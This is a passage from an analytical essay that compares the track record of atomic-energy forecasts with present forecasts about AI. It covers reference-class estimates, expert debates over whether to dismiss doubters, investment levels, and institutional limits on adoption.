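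Some forecasts that come due by 2030 will help to show who is right. LEAP's experts expect AI to use 4 percent of American electricity in 2027 and 7 percent in 2030. More questions from the 2022 tournament come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

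## Whether the atomic record justifies dismissing AI forecasts

People who expect little from AI often point to earlier technologies that fell short of what their promoters promised. Applied to atomic energy, the argument has four steps:

1. Atomic energy inspired grand forecasts.
2. Those forecasts failed.
3. Forecasts about AI are of the same kind.
4. We can therefore set forecasts about AI aside.

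Few writers spell out all four, but some come close. A 2018 City Journal essay on technology forecasts concluded that "most are predictably wrong", and its examples include the atomic cars, atomic aircraft and flying cities that people once imagined. The history website All Our Yesterdays similarly concludes from Strauss's "too cheap to meter" that people caught up in excitement say things that later look absurd.

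The energy scientist Vaclav Smil makes a fuller case in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). He treats nuclear power as a technology that never became as dominant as its promoters expected, partly because companies rushed to adapt submarine reactors for land instead of looking for the best design. According to We Make Money Not Art's review of the book, *Invention and Innovation. A Brief History of Hype and Failure*, he thinks such mistakes and disappointments are likely to recur. In Pictet's *Innovation with grains of salt*, he calls the excitement about energy and health "cautious" compared with the "exaggerated claims" people make for AI.

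That comparison is hard to defend for atomic energy, because few claims about AI go much further than the atomic forecasts did. Soddy imagined thawing the poles and turning deserts green, Strauss expected an end to great famines, and Russell predicted extinction, barbarism or a world government within fifty years. But this similarity helps the case for dismissal, which depends on the two sets of forecasts being alike.

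The strongest argument for dismissing AI forecasts rests on forecasters' ignorance. Nobody in 1954 could calculate how a new source of energy would change prices or wealth, so the grand forecasts came mostly from hope and fear. If nobody can calculate the effects of AI either, grand forecasts about it may be equally uninformative.

Unlike this version of the argument, City Journal's is weakened by the essay's opening, which lists technologies that transformed society, from railways to the internet, and includes the claim that "no one predicted any of them". If that is true, forecasters have expected too little as well as too much, and their poor record is no reason to expect little from AI.

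### The same history turned against the doubters

Others use atomic history to discredit people who doubt AI forecasts. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argued that no event before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives will persuade everyone that it is near. AGI means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Yudkowsky cited two inventors who misjudged their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and ran one in 1942.

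Yudkowsky accepted that people who said flight was decades away had once been right. But he argued that a technology feels equally distant to anyone who can't see how to build it, whether it is fifty years off or two. The date depends on what the best-informed people know, so an average expert's impressions are weak evidence. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes a passage in which he says the choice is to "act despite that, or not act".

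In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the stories of Rutherford, Fermi and Wright that denials by eminent scientists are a reason to be sceptical of a technology, "but not to bet our lives against ...". The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a breakthrough may sometimes come within hours of an authoritative denial. He added that this did not prove AI would end the world.

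These arguments are careful, but Yudkowsky is wrong about Rutherford. He compares Rutherford's "moonshine" remark to AI researchers thinking AGI is far off because their own work feels so difficult. Rutherford had a better reason, since he knew his proton beams used far more energy than they released. He also could not have been dismissing "net energy from atomic fission", as Yudkowsky puts it, because nobody discovered fission until 1938.

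Yudkowsky also thinks people can rarely predict the date of a big development more than a year or two ahead. The atomic forecasts support this only for the years before fission was discovered. Once physicists knew the mechanism, the National Academy of Sciences correctly forecast the bomb nearly four years ahead, and Oppenheimer made good forecasts about nuclear power several decades ahead. Both had inside knowledge, which Yudkowsky allows may help. But if his rule holds for AGI, it counts equally against confident forecasts that AGI is close and that it is far away.

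### Aird's objections and the replies

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird, a researcher on risks to humanity's future, examined Ord and Yudkowsky's historical cases one at a time. He agreed with most of their conclusions but thought the cases were weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky suggested. Readers argued with him in the comments.

Ord writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction "the very next morning" after Rutherford's speech, and adds in a footnote that the speech had provoked Szilard into looking for a way to do what Rutherford had ruled out. Aird thought this made the failure of Rutherford's forecast less surprising, since his denial had helped prompt the discovery that refuted it. A commenter replied that Rutherford could hardly have expected that, so the case shows even more clearly how unpredictable technology is. Aird partly conceded the point.

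The commenter had the better argument, but both of them overestimated how much it mattered that Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without Szilard's help, so the remark probably did little to change when atomic energy arrived.

Aird's objection about Fermi is stronger. Ord says in his main text only that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and mentions in a footnote that Fermi meant ten percent. Aird pointed out that ten percent might have been a reasonable estimate, and a single outcome can't show whether it was. The clearer failure was in communication, because most people would take "remote" to mean much less than ten percent.

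One commenter answered that a good forecast expressed so misleadingly is little better in practice than a bad one. If experts who privately give AGI a 10 percent chance call it remote in public, nobody can learn from listening to them. Aird replied that people can ask experts for a number, as Rabi asked Fermi. Researchers now routinely ask for numbers in AI forecasts, though the panels that gave them still underestimated progress in mathematics.

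Aird also doubted the Wright example, because the evidence for it is a speech Wright gave in 1908. Wright may have misremembered or embellished the story, or he may have been expressing frustration in 1901 rather than making a forecast. Another reader complained that critics can find a reason to excuse any failed forecast if they look hard enough. That complaint is fair, and it is one reason to choose a scoring rule before looking at the cases.

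His most important objection was that the cases were hand-picked. Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell all drew on the same small set of stories, probably because they had read one another or some common source. A writer who wants four failures can find them whether experts are right 99 percent of the time or 1 percent, so four failures are almost no evidence of how often experts are right.

Four failures in a random sample of four forecasts would be strong evidence that experts are often wrong. The chance of drawing four failures is about 1 in 100 million if experts are right 99 percent of the time, and about 96 percent if they are right 1 percent of the time.

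Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that hand-picked cases can be informative if there are few to pick from. He argued that if a list of the 100 most important technologies includes aircraft and atomic weapons, and both took almost the whole world by surprise, then the chance that the next important technology will do so is at least 2 percent. Aird accepted this as a good point about the most important technologies. However, a 2 percent chance is enough to justify some preparation but not to dismiss the doubters.

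### What the scores do to both arguments

The atomic record justifies dismissing AI forecasts only if the atomic forecasts failed. They were largely wrong about dates and social effects, but right that people would release atomic energy.

A reader in 1935 who remembered the 1903 newspaper stories about radium-powered cars, and noticed that nobody was driving one, might have concluded that talk of atomic bombs was equally foolish. The cars never came, but the first atomic bomb exploded ten years later.

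The argument against doubters is weaker than it first appears. None of the seven flat denials from before 1939 was entirely right, but a single development, the use of fission, refuted nearly all of them, so they amount to far fewer than seven independent tests. Four of the five doubters who attached a condition or a time limit were right.

After 1945, whether doubters were right depended on what they doubted. Those who doubted that atomic energy would be cheap were mostly right. They included the power companies that called Strauss's slogan "too cheap to meter" a myth, and Rickover, who doubted that nuclear merchant ships would be economical. Groves and the American intelligence analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb quickly, and they were badly wrong. Someone who ignored all doubters because Rutherford and Bohr had been wrong would have expected electricity to be almost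 free.

Both arguments also depend on the unsupported assumption that if forecasts are usually wrong, they are safe to ignore. Rabi's answer to Fermi, that a ten percent chance of dying is worth worrying about, applies here. Even if nine in ten warnings about a technology prove false, people have good reason to prepare when the predicted disaster would be severe enough.

### How much the choice of past cases matters

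People often estimate a forecast's chances by checking how many forecasts in a reference class, a set of similar past forecasts, came true. The difficulty is deciding which forecasts count as similar. Atomic forecasts about weapons give a very different estimate from those about abundance, meaning cheap energy and atomic vehicles.

With so few cases, raw percentages can be misleading. For example, zero successes in three cases would imply that success is impossible. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds an imaginary success and failure to the record, so that *s* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For weapons, which had 11 successes in 13 cases, the estimate is 12/15, or 80 percent.

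| Reference class | The thing happened | Estimate | The social effect was about the size forecast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 11 of 13 | 80 percent | 0 of 3 | 20 percent |
| Abundance | 2 of 5 | 43 percent | 1 of 3 | 40 percent |
| All 30 forecasts | 22 of 30 | 72 percent | 1 of 10 | 17 percent |

Someone who compares AI with atomic weapons would therefore give an AI forecast an 80 percent chance of coming true, while someone who compares it with atomic abundance would give it 43 percent. The 37-point difference comes entirely from the choice of comparison.

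Changing the question matters even more. When we ask about the social effect instead of whether the thing happened, the estimate for weapons forecasts falls from 80 to 20 percent. The order of the two classes also reverses, but this means little with only three cases in each. The one success is Tybout's forecast that reactors would supply a modest share of American energy, so it doesn't support forecasts of great wealth.

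The estimates are also less reliable than they look, because forecasters often predicted the same event. The 13 weapons forecasts cover only five outcomes: the first bomb, an arms race with larger bombs, a Soviet bomb, a hydrogen bomb, and Russell's three-way choice. Four of the five happened, which gives an estimate of 71 percent. The abundance forecasts cover four outcomes, since Strauss and von Neumann both predicted nearly free electricity. Two of the four happened, which gives an estimate of 50 percent. Counting outcomes instead of forecasts cuts the gap between the two estimates from 37 percentage points to 21.

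Even without that problem, the samples are very small. If they were random, 11 successes in 13 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 55 to 98 percent, and 2 in 5 with a rate from 5 to 85 percent. These ranges overlap, so the two classes might have the same true rate.

AI's own past is another possible reference class, but it too can support opposite conclusions, depending on the period chosen. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes AI's history up to the early 2000s as mainly one of disappointment, in which programs that worked on toy problems failed on practical ones. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of early AI forecasts cites a report that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In a 2017 MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's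 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reader objected that AI had been "ten years away" for longer than the reader had been alive. But expert panels since 2022 have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests and in mathematics.

Dividing an AI forecast into parts makes it easier to choose what to compare each part with. A forecast that AI will be able to solve a certain kind of problem resembles the weapons forecasts, because it comes true if one well-funded group succeeds once. The forecast that AI will make most people rich is closer to the abundance forecasts, because it also requires the technology to be cheap and millions of people and companies to reorganize their work around it.

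### What physics could tell forecasters

The similarities between atomic energy and AI matter only if they affect what atomic forecasts got right or wrong. One important difference is that physics sets a limit on atomic energy. In 1922 Aston could calculate the most energy that fusion could release from a pint of water, and anyone could check his answer.

AI has no comparable figure. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but nobody can convert that physical limit on computing into a limit on what a machine could discover or persuade people to do. Without a known limit, forecasts of superintelligence are harder to check than Aston's and so deserve less confidence, but doubters also have no basis for saying that AI will stop near the human level. Knowing the limit on atomic energy did not prevent Aston's worst mistake, which was about what people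 would achieve with that energy.

Atomic energy and AI are more alike in that both have a natural precedent. Radium and the stars showed that atoms could release vast amounts of energy before anyone knew how to make them do it. Similarly, the human brain shows that matter can think. A group of AI researchers said in a report that superhuman robots were probably not possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell responded by asking what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the brain.

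Russell is right that nobody has such evidence. But a natural example can mislead people about how and when they will achieve the same thing. Radium led many forecasters to expect that people would speed up natural decay, and although the stars run on fusion, nobody has yet built a fusion power station. The brain also does not show that anything far more intelligent than a human is possible, although it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached the limit.

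AI forecasters in 2026 also have more to go on than a natural example, because machines already prove theorems and write software. That makes AI today more like fission after the first reactor than like radium in 1903. The existing process works, and the main disagreement about superintelligence is whether it needs only more of the same engineering, as large reactors did, or a discovery that nobody has made yet, as fusion power may.

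### Money, secrecy and copying

The United States built the bomb in less than four years because a government at war was willing to pay almost anything for it. Forecasters who assumed ordinary budgets, as Bohr did, expected a bomb much later or never. AI companies are now spending even more. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital investments in 2025, largely for AI. That is about 1.3 percent of American output for the year, roughly five times the Manhattan Project's share during the war.

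This suggests that lack of money will not hold AI back soon. But the army did not need to sell its bombs at a profit, whereas investors in AI, like those in nuclear power, expect a return and may stop paying if they don't get one.

Aird also raised a difference in secrecy. Most people learned of the atomic bomb from the news about Hiroshima, and Yudkowsky suggested that AGI might arrive the same way. Aird replied that AI research was far more open than the Manhattan Project. Kokotajlo answered that what matters is how open it will be when the most dramatic advances come, and he expected it to be closed by then. So far, secrecy has not kept Chinese companies nearly as far behind American ones as the Soviet Union was behind the United States in building the bomb.

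Software is also much easier to copy than a reactor. Each nuclear plant takes years to build, and the tenth costs nearly as much as the first. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run thousands of copies at once and offer them to customers around the world the same day. An essay in City Journal similarly distinguishes the physics of energy from the physics of information. Computing hardware now uses over 100 million times less energy per operation than the first computers did, but an engine shrunk to the size of an ant could not move a car. The essay argues from this that energy technology won't improve as computers have, but the same difference is a good reason not to assume that AI will disappoint as atomic cars did.

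Each copy of a model still needs chips, buildings and electricity, so AI, like atomic energy, depends on costly plants. But copying also makes AI's dangers harder to contain. Kennedy's fear of 15 or 20 nuclear powers proved wrong partly because a bomb requires a large plant and material that is hard to make. Copying a model that its developer has made freely available requires no such plant, so a similar forecast about dangerous AI could prove more accurate than his.

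### "Too cheap to meter" again

The most direct link between the two sets of forecasts is Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had applied it to AI by July 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). At an infrastructure conference in March 2026, he said that one of the most important things in the future is to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and admitted that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). He also said there that people would buy intelligence from his company "on a meter".

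Taken literally, those two statements contradict each other. Altman also has a reason to promise abundance because he is selling the product, whereas Strauss did not sell electricity, and the companies that did wanted him to stop making such promises.

Even so, Altman's price forecast has a better chance than Strauss's did. The real price of American electricity fell by about half in 71 years. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. People can already use ChatGPT free or for a fixed monthly fee, within limits. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models usually pay for the amount of text they process. Some intelligence is therefore already unmetered, in the sense Strauss may have had in mind when he compared electricity with water. But customers move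 to newer models and give them longer tasks, so their bills can rise while the price of any given ability falls.

Altman himself has named a better precedent, the transistor, which did become so cheap that people don't count how many they use. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he called it his favourite historical analogy for AI because he expects AI to "seep everywhere" into products for consumers and businesses.

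A low price for AI would still not determine how much richer people become. Free uranium would have left most of an electricity bill unchanged, and cheap AI may likewise leave most of the cost of a house, a medicine or a train journey unchanged. But the comparison may understate AI's effect because AI, unlike uranium, can already do some of the work surrounding the tasks it was bought for. If it learns to do most of that work, the remaining costs could fall too.

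### Whether institutions set the pace

The dispute about how quickly society will adopt AI is mainly about how far AI can reduce those surrounding costs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread like earlier general-purpose technologies, and that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is critical. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal", so they were not forecasting small effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

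Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a new research organization. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organizations can change will limit the pace more than the technology does. They criticize people who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

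Their example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. Sceptics often end their argument with this delay, but Kapoor and his colleagues think the useful question is how to make the trials faster, for instance by doing some of the testing on computers.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. The atomic forecasts show a similar gap between physical effects and social ones.

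The atomic record broadly supports the view that institutions affect how widely a technology is used. France came to rely on reactors far more than the United States did, although both used much the same technology.

Accidents can slow adoption too, though Russell overstates their effect on nuclear power. He notes that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate in the years just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and blames Chernobyl and other accidents. They certainly contributed, and Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl, but the American slowdown began before any of the accidents he names.

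*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, argues that AI may be very different from earlier technologies. oliviahelens also suspects that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong. A better objection is that no reactor could help to rewrite a regulation, run a company or design the next reactor, whereas AI might do all of these. Atomic history can't settle whether it will. So far, AI has sped up writing software much more than releasing it, which fits the view of Kapoor and his colleagues, but the systems that did this are much weaker than those the grand forecasts describe.

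### Three ways to doubt a forecast

People who say they doubt an AI forecast may mean that what it predicts will never happen, will happen later than predicted, or will matter less than predicted. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. The failure of Strauss's forecast is a good reason to doubt that a new technology will make things nearly free, but not to doubt that engineers will get it to work.

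In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The atomic record would justify dismissing this warning outright only if such forecasts failed even on whether the technology can do the job, which is what atomic forecasters predicted best.

Discounting the date is easier to justify, because Amodei was forecasting the effects of his own industry's work. When forecasts of nuclear power stations missed their dates, the stations typically took 1.6 to 2.7 times as long as expected. If the same applied to Amodei's outer limit of five years, the effects would arrive between 2033 and 2038. That range assumes he is wrong about the date, and some forecasters of nuclear power were right. Nor should every AI forecast be stretched in this way, since several results came sooner than independent panels expected.

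Predictions of social effects deserve the largest discount. Eight of the ten atomic forecasts with a social score predicted enormous effects on war or wealth, and none of them has come true so far. Such forecasts could still have a fair chance of coming true. Even if 31 percent of them did, eight independent forecasts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, and these eight were far from independent.

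Unemployment was about 4 percent when Amodei spoke, so he was forecasting a rise of 6 to 16 percentage points. If he overstated the rise tenfold, his forecast would count as a bad miss under the scoring rule, but unemployment would still rise by 0.6 to 1.6 points. In an American workforce of about 170 million, that is between 1 million and 2.7 million more people out of work.
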